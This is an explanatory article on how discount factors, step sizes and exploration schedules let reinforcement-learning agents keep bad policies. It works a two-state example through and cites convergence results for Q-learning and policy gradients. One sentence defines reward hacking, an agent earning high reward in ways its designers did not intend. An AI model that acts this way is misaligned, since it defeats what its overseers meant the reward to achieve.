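# How long horizons and discounting can keep reward-trained agents in bad policies

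## What is a persistent bad policy, and what does a discount factor do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment (such as the position of the pieces on a board), takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. Unlike a program that learns from labelled examples, it is never shown the right action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, call the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state its policy. A policy may be random, with a probability for each action.

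Training normally improves an agent's policy, but sometimes the agent settles into a persistent bad policy, which is clearly worse than one it could have learned and which it keeps through much further training. One possible cause is how much weight the agent's objective gives to the distant future. A single number, the discount factor, controls this weight.

### Discounting

Some tasks fall into episodes, which are complete attempts such as a game of chess or a run through a maze, and the environment resets after each. Other tasks simply go on. In both cases the agent aims at the return, the sum of all its rewards from now on, and in a task that never ends this sum can be infinite. The usual remedy is to multiply each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step it lies in the future:

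G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. This quantity is also the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count, although rewards beyond it still have some weight. At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and a reward thirty steps after the next one still counts for 4% of its undiscounted value. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also interprets 1−γ as the chance that the interaction ends at each step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 means the interaction lasts about two seconds on average.

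Discounting also makes a reward worth more the sooner an agent reaches it. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a robot receives 1 for escaping a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. It shows no improvement because every policy that eventually escapes earns exactly 1, however long the robot wanders. Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. This small difference is enough to make the shorter path better.

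*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) distinguishes two sources of γ. Sometimes γ describes part of the problem, such as an interest rate or the risk that a machine breaks down. In other cases it corresponds to nothing in the world, and the designer adds it to keep the sums finite and the algorithm well behaved. Setting this second kind of γ too low makes a worse policy optimal, while setting it higher than necessary slows learning. Every problem with finitely many states and actions has a critical discount factor, above which one policy remains optimal all the way up to 1. In one small navigation task, Dewanto and Gallagher found a critical value of about 0.83, and a learner with γ near it reached the best long-run reward sooner than learners with a higher γ. The critical value varies between environments and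 is hard to compute even with exact knowledge of the environment.

Below the critical value, the best choice can change more than once as γ increases. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where going left gives an immediate reward of 10, while going right gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 over three steps. Going right is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, so both very short-sighted and very far-sighted agents should go left.

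### A world with two states

The example to keep in mind is even smaller, with just two states, home and away. At home, "stay" gives a reward of 1, while "leave" gives 0 and moves the agent away. When the agent is away, "stay" gives a reward of 2, while "return" gives 0 and moves the agent home. The agent keeps acting forever.

An agent that always stays home gets a reward of 1 at every step, so its return is 1/(1−γ). An agent that leaves and then stays away gets 0 on the first step and 2 on every later step, so its return is 2γ/(1−γ). Leaving therefore gives the higher return when γ is greater than 1/2, and the two returns are equal when γ is exactly 1/2.

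| Course of action, starting at home | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home for good | 1.67 | 10 | 100 |
| Leave and stay away | 1.33 | 18 | 198 |
| Stay home one more step, then leave and stay away | 1.53 | 17.2 | 197.02 |
| Leave, come straight back, then stay home | 0.27 | 8.1 | 98.01 |

Sutton and Barto give a very similar problem as an exercise. Their agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one step later, and the best choice also changes at γ = 1/2. Their agent returns to the choice every second step whatever it does, but here an agent that stays home never leaves its state and so learns nothing about the other one.

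Leaving home increases the agent's return only if it then stays away. If it comes straight back, it earns nothing for two steps, and at γ = 0.9 the excursion is worth 8.1, compared with 10 for staying home. Delaying the move by one step reduces the value only slightly, by 0.8 out of 18 at γ = 0.9 and by 0.98 out of 198 at γ = 0.99. This difference in value between the best action and the next best is the action gap. In the two-state world it equals 2γ − 1, so it can never exceed 1, while the values themselves grow without limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, a learner that estimates values has to detect a difference of about 1 between numbers near 200, which is why a high γ starts to cause it difficulty.

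### Three things called a horizon

An agent's "horizon" can mean the discount factor in its objective, the length of its episodes, or how far ahead it plans when it acts. These can vary independently, as the two-state world shows.

If rewards are not discounted and the world resets after T steps, staying home earns T and leaving at once earns 2(T−1), so leaving is better in any episode longer than two steps. The best policy now also depends on how many steps remain, because an agent at home on the last step should stay and collect the reward of 1. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of basketball, where a shot from beyond half court is the right choice only in the final seconds.

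An agent does not need a high γ just because its episodes are long. Samiei and colleagues gave agents up to 5,000 steps to collect 40 rewards scattered over a grid, and the best discount factors had effective horizons of only 16 and 32 steps. In another task, the agent had up to 2,500 steps to reach a single distant goal, and the best effective horizons were between 32 and 512 steps. This second task needed a longer effective horizon despite its shorter step limit, presumably because its main reward was further away.

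Some agents use a model of their environment to search through possible futures before they move. Planning depth is how many steps ahead they search. Suppose the objective has γ = 0.9, and an agent at home adds up the discounted rewards it can foresee. If it looks two steps ahead, staying totals 1.9 and leaving totals 1.8, so it stays. If it looks three steps ahead, staying totals 2.71 and leaving totals 3.42, so it leaves. The objective is the same in both cases. An agent can also be far-sighted without searching if it has good estimates of each action's long-run value.

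### How agents learn

Such an estimate is called an action value, or Q-value. It is the discounted reward expected from taking an action in a state and following a given policy afterwards. An agent with the correct action values for the best policy only needs to pick the action with the highest value. Sutton and Barto compare action values to a cache that already stores the results of looking ahead.

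Value learners try to estimate these numbers from experience. In a tabular problem, one small enough for the learner to store a separate number for every state and action, the two-state world needs four. The best-known method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. After each step it applies the rule

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the state, a the action taken, r the reward, s′ the next state, and α a step size that sets how far the old estimate moves. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. If the table starts at zero, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and the agent stays home, the estimate for staying rises from 0 to 0.1. On the next step the target is 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09, and the estimate moves to 0.199. If the agent keeps staying home, the estimate slowly rises towards 10.

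Part of that target was the learner's own earlier estimate. Updating one estimate using another is called bootstrapping. A learner using the alternative, the Monte Carlo method, waits for the full outcome and uses that instead. An example from Sutton and Barto shows how much the two can differ. A learner has seen eight episodes. One began in state A, passed through state B and ended with no reward. The other seven began in B, and six of them ended with a reward of 1. Either method gives B a value of 3/4. A Monte Carlo learner values A at 0, because the only episode through A earned nothing, while a bootstrapping learner values it at 3/4, because A led to B. The bootstrapped estimate will usually predict better, but any error in the estimate for B passes on to A.

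Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the probabilities of actions in the direction that raises expected reward. Many also estimate values, but only to reduce the noise in those adjustments. Most methods for training language models with reinforcement learning are of this kind. Murphy notes that, for many common kinds of policy, policy-gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change improves, although a large change might.

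Both families learn only from what the agent actually tries, so the agent has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that do not look best. A common method, ε-greedy exploration, takes the best-looking action with probability 1−ε and a random one otherwise. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the worse-looking action 5% of the time. A policy-gradient learner usually relies on the randomness of its own policy to explore, so it gathers less evidence about an action as the probability of that action falls.

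### Why a bad policy can last

A theorem guarantees that the estimates in tabular Q-learning converge, with probability 1, to the correct action values if the learner keeps updating every state-action pair and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Sutton and Barto call the continued updating a minimal requirement, because any method must meet it to find the best behaviour in general. But the theorem doesn't limit how long convergence takes, and it no longer applies once the agent stops trying some state-action pairs.

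If the agent keeps trying every action, a bad policy can persist only because correction is slow. Enough further training will correct it, though this may take impractically long. Sutton and Barto describe a mild case. From the starting state, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0, while going left leads to a choice among many actions whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely. Going left is therefore always a mistake, but Q-learning at first strongly favors it because its update rule uses the highest of many noisy estimates, which is probably too high. Further experience removes most of this preference. Episodes last at most two steps and γ is 1, so discounting does not contribute to the error.

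Lock-in is persistence that has a positive chance of never ending, because the agent stops collecting the data that would correct it. Suppose an agent at home, with γ = 0.9, estimates that staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 5, and always takes the action with the higher estimate. Leaving is really worth 18, but the agent never leaves, so its estimate stays at 5 and more training only adds experience of home. Whether the agent gets locked in can depend on how quickly exploration declines. If it picks a random action with probability 1/t at step t, it will keep leaving home, though less and less often. With probability 1/t², the expected number of further departures is finite, and it may never leave again. Slow correction and lock-in can look identical over any limited stretch of training, so the test is whether the agent still tries the alternative.

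In both cases the policy falls short by the agent's own objective. A policy can also be optimal for the given reward but bad for people. This happens in reward hacking, where an agent earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend. The wandering maze robot is a harmless example. Its learning worked correctly, so more training will not help. Setting the discount factor too low has much the same effect. At γ = 0.4, staying home is optimal for an agent in the two-state world, even if its designer would much prefer 2 per step to 1, and only changing the objective will make it leave.

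A persistent bad policy is one that survives training updates, which is different from an agent refusing to give up on a task. An agent that runs the same failing command forty times within one episode is persistent in the everyday sense, but the next round of training may remove that behavior. A habit of giving up after one attempt is a persistent bad policy if training fails to remove it.

Persistent behaviour within an episode can still prevent learning. Sutton and Barto point out that in some grid worlds a policy may keep the agent in the same square forever, so the episode never ends. A Monte Carlo learner updates only at the end of an episode, so it would never update. A learner that updates after every step soon learns during the episode that the policy is poor, and switches to another.

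## Why can a value learner with a high discount factor keep a wrong policy?

A value learner picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it keeps a wrong policy for as long as its errors give the wrong action the highest estimate. A high discount factor can prolong this because it makes the errors shrink more slowly and often leaves the learner comparing large values that differ very little. How much harm this does depends heavily on the algorithm's step sizes and starting values, and on whether the agent keeps exploring.

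### How slowly a wrong value fades

Take the smallest possible case, with one state, one action and a reward of 0 at every step. The correct value is 0, but the learner starts with some wrong estimate Q. The Q-learning target is the reward plus γ times the best estimate for the next state, which here is just γQ. The update is therefore

Q ← Q + α(γQ − Q) = [1 − α(1−γ)] Q

Each update multiplies the error by 1 − α(1−γ), where α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is 0.99, and the error halves in about 69 updates. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the factor 0.999, and the error then takes about 693 updates to halve. The number of updates needed grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

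Bootstrapping makes the error shrink slowly. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward a target that is 99% of the old estimate. If the target were the true return, each update would multiply the error by 1 − α at any γ, and the error would halve in about seven updates.

When rewards or transitions are random, a constant step size keeps the estimate moving with the latest outcomes, so it never settles. The convergence theorem for tabular Q-learning therefore requires step sizes that shrink. A step size of 1/t at the t-th update satisfies the theorem and makes the estimate a plain average of all the targets so far. But at a high γ it converges very slowly, because the earliest targets contain the worst estimates and count as much as later ones.

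The k-th update multiplies the error by 1 − (1−γ)/k, so after t updates the fraction of the error that remains is roughly t^−(1−γ). Halving the error therefore takes roughly 2^(1/(1−γ)) updates, which is about 1,000 at γ = 0.9 and about 10^30 at γ = 0.99. The error actually falls slightly faster than this approximation, which cuts both numbers by almost half. At a billion updates a second, 10^30 updates would take about 30 trillion years.

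Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved that with step sizes of 1/t, the time Q-learning takes to converge can grow exponentially in 1/(1−γ). They also gave a simple example in which this step size makes exponential time unavoidable. With step sizes of 1/t^ω, for ω between 1/2 and 1, the dependence is only polynomial. In the one-state world with ω = 0.8, halving the error takes about 60 updates at γ = 0.9 and about 700,000 at γ = 0.99, which is slow but feasible.

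Uneven exploration slows convergence further. In *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, Szepesvári (1997) derived an error rate of order t^(−R(1−γ)) for high γ, where R is how often the learner updates its least-visited state-action pair divided by how often it updates its most-visited one. If one pair gets ten times as many updates as another, R is at most 0.1. At γ = 0.9, R(1−γ) is then at most 0.01, which is the value for a learner with γ = 0.99 that updates every pair equally often.

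A small change to the step size removes the exponential. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (Wainwright, 2019) analyzes steps of 1/(1 + (1−γ)t), which shrink more slowly when γ is high. In the one-state world, the factors by which successive updates shrink the error then cancel when multiplied, leaving exactly 1/(1 + (1−γ)t) of the error after t updates. The error halves after 1/(1−γ) updates, or one effective horizon.

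| Step size at update t | Updates to halve the error, γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69 | 693 |
| 1/t | about 1,000 | about 10^30 |
| 1/t^0.8 | about 60 | about 700,000 |
| 1/(1 + (1−γ)t) | 10 | 100 |

Real problems also have noise, which makes the dependence on γ steeper than in this table. Wainwright proved that, with the rescaled steps, the number of updates needed for a given accuracy grows at most as the fifth power of 1/(1−γ), ignoring logarithms. He also simulated a five-state problem whose difficulty rises with γ, running it 1,000 times for each γ from 0.60 to 0.90. The number of updates grew as almost exactly the fourth power of 1/(1−γ). If that continued, going from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 would multiply the number of updates by 10,000. Some of this growth is unavoidable, since even the best possible method needs a number of samples that grows as the third power in the worst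 case.

These results are about the accuracy of values, not the quality of a policy. In Wainwright's five-state problem, the only real choice is between going left and going right, and both are equally good, so even a learner with badly wrong values at γ = 0.9 can't have a wrong policy.

### When a wrong value becomes a wrong choice

An error changes the policy only if it changes which action ranks highest. If every estimate is too high by 50, the ranking stays the same. At a high γ, much of each value is a shared constant like this. Dewanto and Gallagher give the standard expansion of a policy's value in a state, which goes back to David Blackwell in 1962. The value is the policy's average reward per step divided by 1−γ, plus a term for the advantage of starting in that state, plus a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1. Only the first term grows without limit, and in many problems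 it is the same for every state.

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a loop of three states, where one step gives a reward of 3 and the other two give nothing. At γ = 0.8, the best and worst states have values of 6.15 and 3.93. At γ = 0.99, the values are much larger, 101.01 and 98.99, but the difference between them has shrunk slightly, from 2.22 to 2.02. A learner whose estimates are within 2% of the true values could therefore rank the two states in either order at γ = 0.99.

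The two-state world, where home gives a reward of 1 per step and away gives 2, has the same property. Its action gap falls from 4.4% of the value of leaving at γ = 0.9 to 0.5% at γ = 0.99. The difference in value between whole policies grows with the horizon, so when the horizon is long, an agent loses a lot of reward by staying home forever but relatively little by staying one more step.

When the only reward is at a goal, the action gap itself shrinks as γ approaches 1. In Murphy's comparison of a 15-step path with a 17-step path, the difference in value is about 0.039 at γ = 0.9, 0.017 at γ = 0.99 and 0.002 at γ = 0.999. The gap is largest at about γ = 0.94, and it is also tiny at a low γ, because the reward is then worth almost nothing by either path.

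Q-learning adds a further error by using the highest of several noisy estimates. Thrun and Schwartz (1993) calculated the size of this error in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose n actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error, spread evenly between −b and b. The errors average 0, but the largest averages b(n−1)/(n+1). With five actions and b = 0.3, this is 0.2.

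Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to preceding states. If every state has five equally good actions and the noise never goes away, each target contains γ times the sum of the next state's excess and a new 0.2. The total excess settles at 0.2γ/(1−γ), which is 1.8 at γ = 0.9 and 19.8 at γ = 0.99.

The excess would do no harm if it were the same everywhere, but it varies with the number of near-equal actions in each state. Thrun and Schwartz calculated when it can reverse a ranking, using a path to a goal with a reward of 1, where estimates should rise with every step towards the goal. With five actions and b = 0.1, they expect Q-learning to fail on a six-step path unless γ is between about 0.67 and 0.90. On a seven-step path the range narrows to between 0.82 and 0.85, and on longer paths no γ works. If γ is too high, neighboring states have nearly the same value, and if it is too low,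 states far from the goal all have values near zero. These calculations are pessimistic because they assume the largest possible overestimation.

Thrun and Schwartz also tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Their best learner did well at moderate values of γ but failed completely at 0.98, the highest they tried. One less successful version often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no correct value could be above 1.

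These learners all estimated values with neural networks or by generalizing from stored examples, not with tables. In a table, more data averages out the noise, so overestimates are corrected, but slowly. A network with limited capacity may keep some error however long it trains, so its overestimates can persist.

### The two-state world, worked through

In the two-state world, a wrong starting value can keep the agent at home. Suppose it has lived there long enough to learn correctly that staying home forever is worth 1/(1−γ) and returning home from away is worth γ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, these are 10 and 9. It has never stayed away, so its estimate for doing so is still at its starting value of 0, although the true value is 2/(1−γ), or 20.

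When the agent tries staying away, it receives 2 and is still away, where returning is the option with the highest estimated value. The target is therefore 2 + γ × γ/(1−γ), which is 10.1 at γ = 0.9. With α = 0.1, each try moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the target, so after n tries it equals 10.1 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). Staying away looks better than returning only once this estimate passes 9, which happens on the 22nd try, when it rises from 8.99 to 9.11.

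For any γ, the target is higher than the value of returning by exactly 2 − γ. As γ rises, this margin shrinks towards 1, while both numbers grow without limit. The estimate for staying away overtakes the one for returning when

0.9ⁿ < (2−γ)(1−γ) / (1 + (1−γ)²)

When γ is high, the right-hand side is close to 1−γ, so the number of tries grows with the logarithm of the effective horizon. Making the horizon ten times longer adds about 22 tries.

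| γ | Value of returning | Target for staying away | Tries needed | Average steps with 10% random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 7 | 2,800 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10.1 | 22 | 8,800 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 100.01 | 44 | 17,600 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 1,000.001 | 66 | 26,400 |

A greedy agent, one that always takes the action with the highest estimate, never makes any of these tries, though even 66 in a row would not take long. At home, with γ = 0.9, it estimates the value of leaving at 8.1, because it expects to come straight back, and the value of staying at 10. If someone placed the agent away from home, it would compare 0 for staying away with 9 for returning, and return at once. Its estimate for staying away would remain at 0 forever. This is lock-in, and it happens at every γ in the table.

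An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 does escape the wrong policy. It tries staying away only when it takes the worse-looking action twice in a row, once to leave and once to stay away. Each has a 5% chance, so this happens on average once every 400 steps, which gives the last column of the table.

Once staying away looks better than returning, the agent learns much faster, because whenever it happens to be away, it now chooses to stay, for about 20 steps at a time on average. The estimated value of staying still has to reach 1/(γ(1−γ)), or 11.1 at γ = 0.9, before leaving home looks worthwhile. That takes about 20 more tries at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99.

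The need for two unlikely actions in a row becomes decisive when exploration declines over time. An agent that acts randomly with probability 1/t at step t never stops leaving home, but the chance that it leaves and then stays away is only about 1/(4t²). Added up over an endless run, these chances give an expected number of tries of only 1/4. An agent that needs 22 tries therefore has at most about a 1% chance of ever making them all, and even for the 7 tries needed at γ = 0.6 the chance is below 4%. A higher γ makes escape less likely, but the exploration schedule already makes it very unlikely.

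Agents get stuck in a similar way in much larger problems. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor without ever resetting it. In a run with DDPG, a method that learns action values with a neural network, the robot spent a long time in a small range of low, poorly rewarded positions, although a way out existed. Returning the robot to its starting position at random, about once every 1,000 steps, got it out of these positions and made exploration much easier.

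### How much of this belongs to the algorithm?

In the two-state world, the agent needs many tries mainly because its step size is small. With α = 1, a single try would be enough at any γ, because the target always exceeds the value of returning. If the step size is instead 1/n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action, the first step is also 1 and erases the wrong starting value. On the fourth try, the estimate becomes high enough to make leaving home worthwhile, both at γ = 0.9 and at γ = 0.99.

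This is the same kind of schedule that needed 10^30 updates in the one-state world. Here too, the estimate would take extremely long to get close to its true value of 200 at γ = 0.99, but the policy is right after four tries. Large first steps are riskier when outcomes are random, because after one unlucky try the agent might never choose that action again.

Other schedules are designed to combine large early steps with little noise at the end. *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (Meyn, 2023) describes the tabular algorithm as convergent but very slow, and surveys ways to speed it up, such as keeping the steps fairly large and averaging the successive estimates. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* (2026) studies steps that shrink linearly to zero at a preset final update. In the one-state world, starting from a step of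 0.1, such a schedule would need a run of about 140 updates to halve the error at γ = 0.9 and about 1,400 at γ = 0.99.

#### Optimistic starting values

Another remedy is to begin with estimates that are too high. If rewards are never above 2, no value can exceed 2/(1−γ), so the learner can start all four estimates there. Trying any action then lowers its estimate, except for staying away, which is worth exactly 2/(1−γ). With α = 0.1 and any γ, a purely greedy agent leaves home for good by its sixth step, even if it breaks every tie the wrong way.

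Optimism takes longer in a world with thousands of states, because the agent has to try every action in every state until the estimate falls. The inflated estimates are themselves wrong, and at a high γ they fade slowly. Some agents instead plan their exploration, and a long horizon can help them.

#### Centering the rewards

Naik and colleagues propose subtracting the average reward from every reward before learning. This removes the large constant that all the values share, so the learner only has to estimate how the values differ. In their three-state loop, the centered values at γ = 0.99 are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, almost the same as at γ = 0.9.

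In the two-state world, an agent at home has an average reward of 1. Centering subtracts this average from each reward, so staying home is worth 0 and returning is worth −1 at any γ. The starting estimate of 0 for staying away is then higher than the value of returning, so the agent will stay the first time it is away, though it still has to leave home once. Centering acts here as a form of optimism, because starting at 0 with rewards reduced by 1 is exactly equivalent to starting at 1/(1−γ) with the original rewards.

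Adding a constant to the rewards has the opposite effect. Suppose every reward in the two-state world, including those for moving, goes up by 10. The best policy is unchanged, but at γ = 0.9 returning is now worth 109, and the agent needs 44 tries to discover that staying away is better, the same number as at γ = 0.99 with the original rewards. The learner is therefore slowed by the size of the shared constant, which depends on the average reward as well as on γ.

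Naik and colleagues tested centering on a queueing problem, with 50 runs for each setting. Q-learning with centering still performed well when the discount factor was very close to 1, while ordinary Q-learning got worse as the discount factor rose. Adding a constant to the rewards badly hurt the ordinary learners but didn't affect those with centering. The researchers point out that ordinary Q-learning would eventually reach the right values in a tabular problem, so the benefit of centering there is faster learning.

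The average reward can be hard to estimate when the agent explores a lot, because the rewards it collects reflect its exploration rather than the policy it is learning about. An error of k in the average shifts every centered value by k/(1−γ). Naik and colleagues therefore also developed a version that corrects the average using the errors in the value estimates.

#### Relative Q-learning

Devraj and Meyn (2020), in *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance*, make the stronger claim that a discount factor near 1 is a relatively minor obstacle. They first confirm that the usual algorithm is slow. With step sizes of 1/n and a γ of at least 1/2, its mean squared error falls no faster than 1/n^(2(1−γ)), the square of the rate in the one-state world. Making the steps 1/(1−γ) times larger restores the normal rate of 1/n, but the remaining error still grows as the square of 1/(1−γ).

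Devraj and Meyn's alternative, relative Q-learning, subtracts δ times a reference estimate from every target. The reference can be the current estimate for one fixed state and action. In the one-state world, each update then multiplies the error by 1 − α(1−γ+δ). If δ equals γ, this factor is 1 − α, so at α = 0.1 the error halves in seven updates however high γ is. In a six-state shortest-path problem, they found that raising γ from 0.999 to 0.9999 did not affect relative Q-learning.

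This seems to contradict the proof that the best possible method needs more samples as γ rises. Devraj and Meyn point out that the proof applies to learning the full values, while choosing actions only requires the differences between them. They also show that, with the same step sizes, the long-run errors in these differences have the same variance in both algorithms. So ordinary Q-learning is no slower at learning the differences that decide the policy, and its very long waiting times come from learning a constant that doesn't affect which action is chosen.

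That conclusion assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that its estimates are already close to correct, but neither is true of a locked-in agent. In the two-state example, the estimates also have different errors. One is far too low, while the value of returning is correct if the agent then stays home. Subtracting a reference changes the ranking only if it moves the starting estimate relative to the others, as centering does.

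Some problems also stay hard for relative Q-learning. Its long-run error depends on 1/(1−ρ*γ) instead of 1/(1−γ), where ρ* measures how slowly the effect of the starting state fades under the best policy. In the two-state world ρ* is 0, because an agent following that policy is away after one step wherever it started. If the agent took thousands of steps to drift from one region to another, ρ* would be close to 1 and relative Q-learning would lose most of its advantage.

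### Does a high discount factor slow learning in practice?

In larger problems, the remedies help but do not remove the effect. Wan and colleagues tested five well-known algorithms on 21 tasks without fixed episodes, most involving simulated robots and the rest Atari games. All five performed poorly when γ was large or when every reward included a constant offset. Centering made them insensitive to the offset and improved performance on many tasks. Final performance still declined as γ approached 1, but much less steeply than without centering. Devraj and Meyn's method, which subtracts a reference value computed here from a set of selected states, helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

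The remaining decline could come partly from the neural networks that all these algorithms use, which can retain errors that a table would average away. It could also come from scarce data, which separately favor a lower γ. Wan and colleagues conclude that tuning γ is still worthwhile, particularly on complex tasks.

In one recent tabular experiment, however, γ made almost no difference to learning speed. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) used a grid world called WindyCliff, 300 cells wide and 150 high. The start and the goal are 20 columns apart on the bottom row, and the rest of that row is a cliff. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, while stepping off the cliff gives a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start. After each action, wind has a 0.5% chance of pushing the agent three cells towards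 the edge.

In one experiment, Q-learning agents took about the same time to learn at all ten discount factors tested, from 0.3 to 0.99. Learning time was the time until the agents' typical route was at most 1.5 times as long as the best one. This measure could detect differences, because randomly sending agents back to the start in the same world changed the learning time strongly.

The discount factor did change which route was best. At a low γ, the best route is a long detour well away from the cliff, because the distant goal counts for little next to the risk of falling. A higher γ makes a shorter route closer to the edge best. Zhou and colleagues measured each agent against the best route for its own γ, so equal learning times don't mean that the agents learned the same behavior.

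WindyCliff also lacks most of the conditions that make a high γ harmful. All estimates start at 0 and most rewards are 0, so there is no large shared constant to learn. Once value from the goal propagates to a cell, the action leading toward the goal has a positive estimate, which is higher than the zeros around it at any γ. The agents also took random actions half the time throughout training and used a large step size of 0.5.

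With those two settings, even the agent in the two-state world would recover quickly. It would come to value staying away above returning after 4 tries at γ = 0.9 and 7 at γ = 0.99, or about 64 and 112 steps on average. Zhou and colleagues checked their agents' routes only every 2,000 steps, so they would not have seen a difference that small.

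## Why do policy-gradient learners get stuck, and how much of it is due to the horizon?

A policy-gradient learner can keep a bad policy even if it has the exact value of every action. It improves only by shifting probability from worse actions to better ones, and these shifts can become so small that its behavior doesn't visibly change for millions of updates. In tasks with many steps, this can happen even without bad luck. Real learners also have to estimate the gradient from their own attempts, and some can then get stuck on a bad policy permanently, even in one-step problems, where the horizon plays no role.

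### How probability moves between actions

Most of the theory concerns softmax policies. A softmax policy stores a number for each action in each state, the action's preference, and picks actions with probabilities proportional to e raised to these preferences. Raising a preference by 1 multiplies the action's odds by about 2.7. An exact gradient step, meaning one without sampling error, changes each preference in proportion to

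(discounted visits to the state) × (probability of the action) × (advantage of the action)

An action's advantage in a state is its value there minus the current policy's average value there. If every advantage is near zero, the agent has little left to learn. But policy-gradient updates multiply each advantage by how often the agent reaches the state and picks the action. This product is also near zero for an excellent action that the agent almost never picks, or one in a state it almost never reaches.

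In the two-state world, leaving home is worthwhile only if the agent then stays away. At γ = 0.9, leaving is better than staying home if the agent's probability of staying away is above 70% per step. Suppose every run begins at home and the agent initially picks both actions equally often in both states. Leaving is then worse than staying home at first, and its probability falls from 50% to about 47%. By that point the agent has learned to stay away often enough that leaving is better, and the probability of leaving starts to rise.

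Now suppose the agent starts out leaving only 5% of the time and, when away, staying away only 5% of the time. The gradient again lowers the probability of leaving. But the agent learns about staying away only in proportion to how often it leaves, so this learning slows down as well. By the time the probability of staying away passes 70%, the probability of leaving is below 10^−15. With a step size of 0.002, reaching that point takes more than 10^16 updates.

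This calculation uses exact gradients, so chance plays no part in the result. The discount factor has very little effect, since the probability of leaving home falls about as low at γ = 0.99. The starting state matters far more. If half of all runs begin away from home, the agent practices staying away regardless of what it does at home. The probability of leaving then falls only to about 0.2%, and the agent escapes after roughly 10,000 updates.

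### Long chains and vanishing gradients

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves how severe this can become when the reward is many steps away. The agent starts at one end of a row of H + 2 states. One of its four actions moves it forward and the others move it back. The only reward is 1 per step at the far end. The discount factor γ is H/(H+1), so the effective horizon is H + 1, about the length of the row.

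If the agent moves forward a quarter of the time, it drifts backward. From one step along the row, its chance of reaching step 20 before it returns to the start is 2/(3²⁰ − 1), less than one in a billion. Each extra step of distance divides this chance by about three. The expected reward therefore hardly depends on what the agent would do near the far end, and a small change to its policy adds almost no reward.

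The formal result assumes that the gradients are exact, every run begins in the same state, and the learner adjusts the action probabilities directly instead of through preferences. It also assumes that every action has some probability in every state, but that the forward action always has less than 1/4. For long rows, the size of the gradient is then at most (1/3)^(H/4), although the policy falls short of the best return by about (H+1)/8 or more. At γ = 0.999, the row has 1,001 states and the best return is about 368. A policy that meets these conditions falls short by about 125 or more, but its gradient is smaller than 10^−119.

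Many higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use the curvature of the objective to escape flat regions don't help either. A learner working from samples would do even worse, because it would almost never receive a reward and would usually estimate the gradient as exactly zero.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that algorithms that deliberately seek out unfamiliar states solve this problem with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the length of the row. The difficulty therefore comes from following the gradient from a single starting state, not from the problem itself.

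If training can start in any state, those methods also have a polynomial guarantee. For methods that adjust probabilities directly, the bound grows as the sixth power of 1/(1−γ) and with the mismatch between where training starts and where the best policy spends its time. With a single starting state, this mismatch can be infinite, which makes the bound useless. For softmax policies, Agarwal and colleagues proved that exact gradients reach the best policy in the limit if every state can be a starting state. They had no bound on how long this takes, but conjectured that it could be exponentially slow.

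### A cascade of waiting

It can be slower than exponential. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a problem with at most three actions per state in which every state is equally likely to be the starting state. The initial policy picks all actions equally often and the gradients are exact. The number of updates needed to get close to the best policy is still at least

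(c₁/η) |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

where |S| is the number of states, η is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The effective horizon appears in an exponent of an exponent.

The core of the problem is a chain of states with a reward of nearly 1 at the end. The best choice in each state is always to continue along the chain, which gives no immediate reward. The agent can also stop and collect about 0.5, or take a gamble that gives slightly less than stopping but has a small chance of moving it two states further along.

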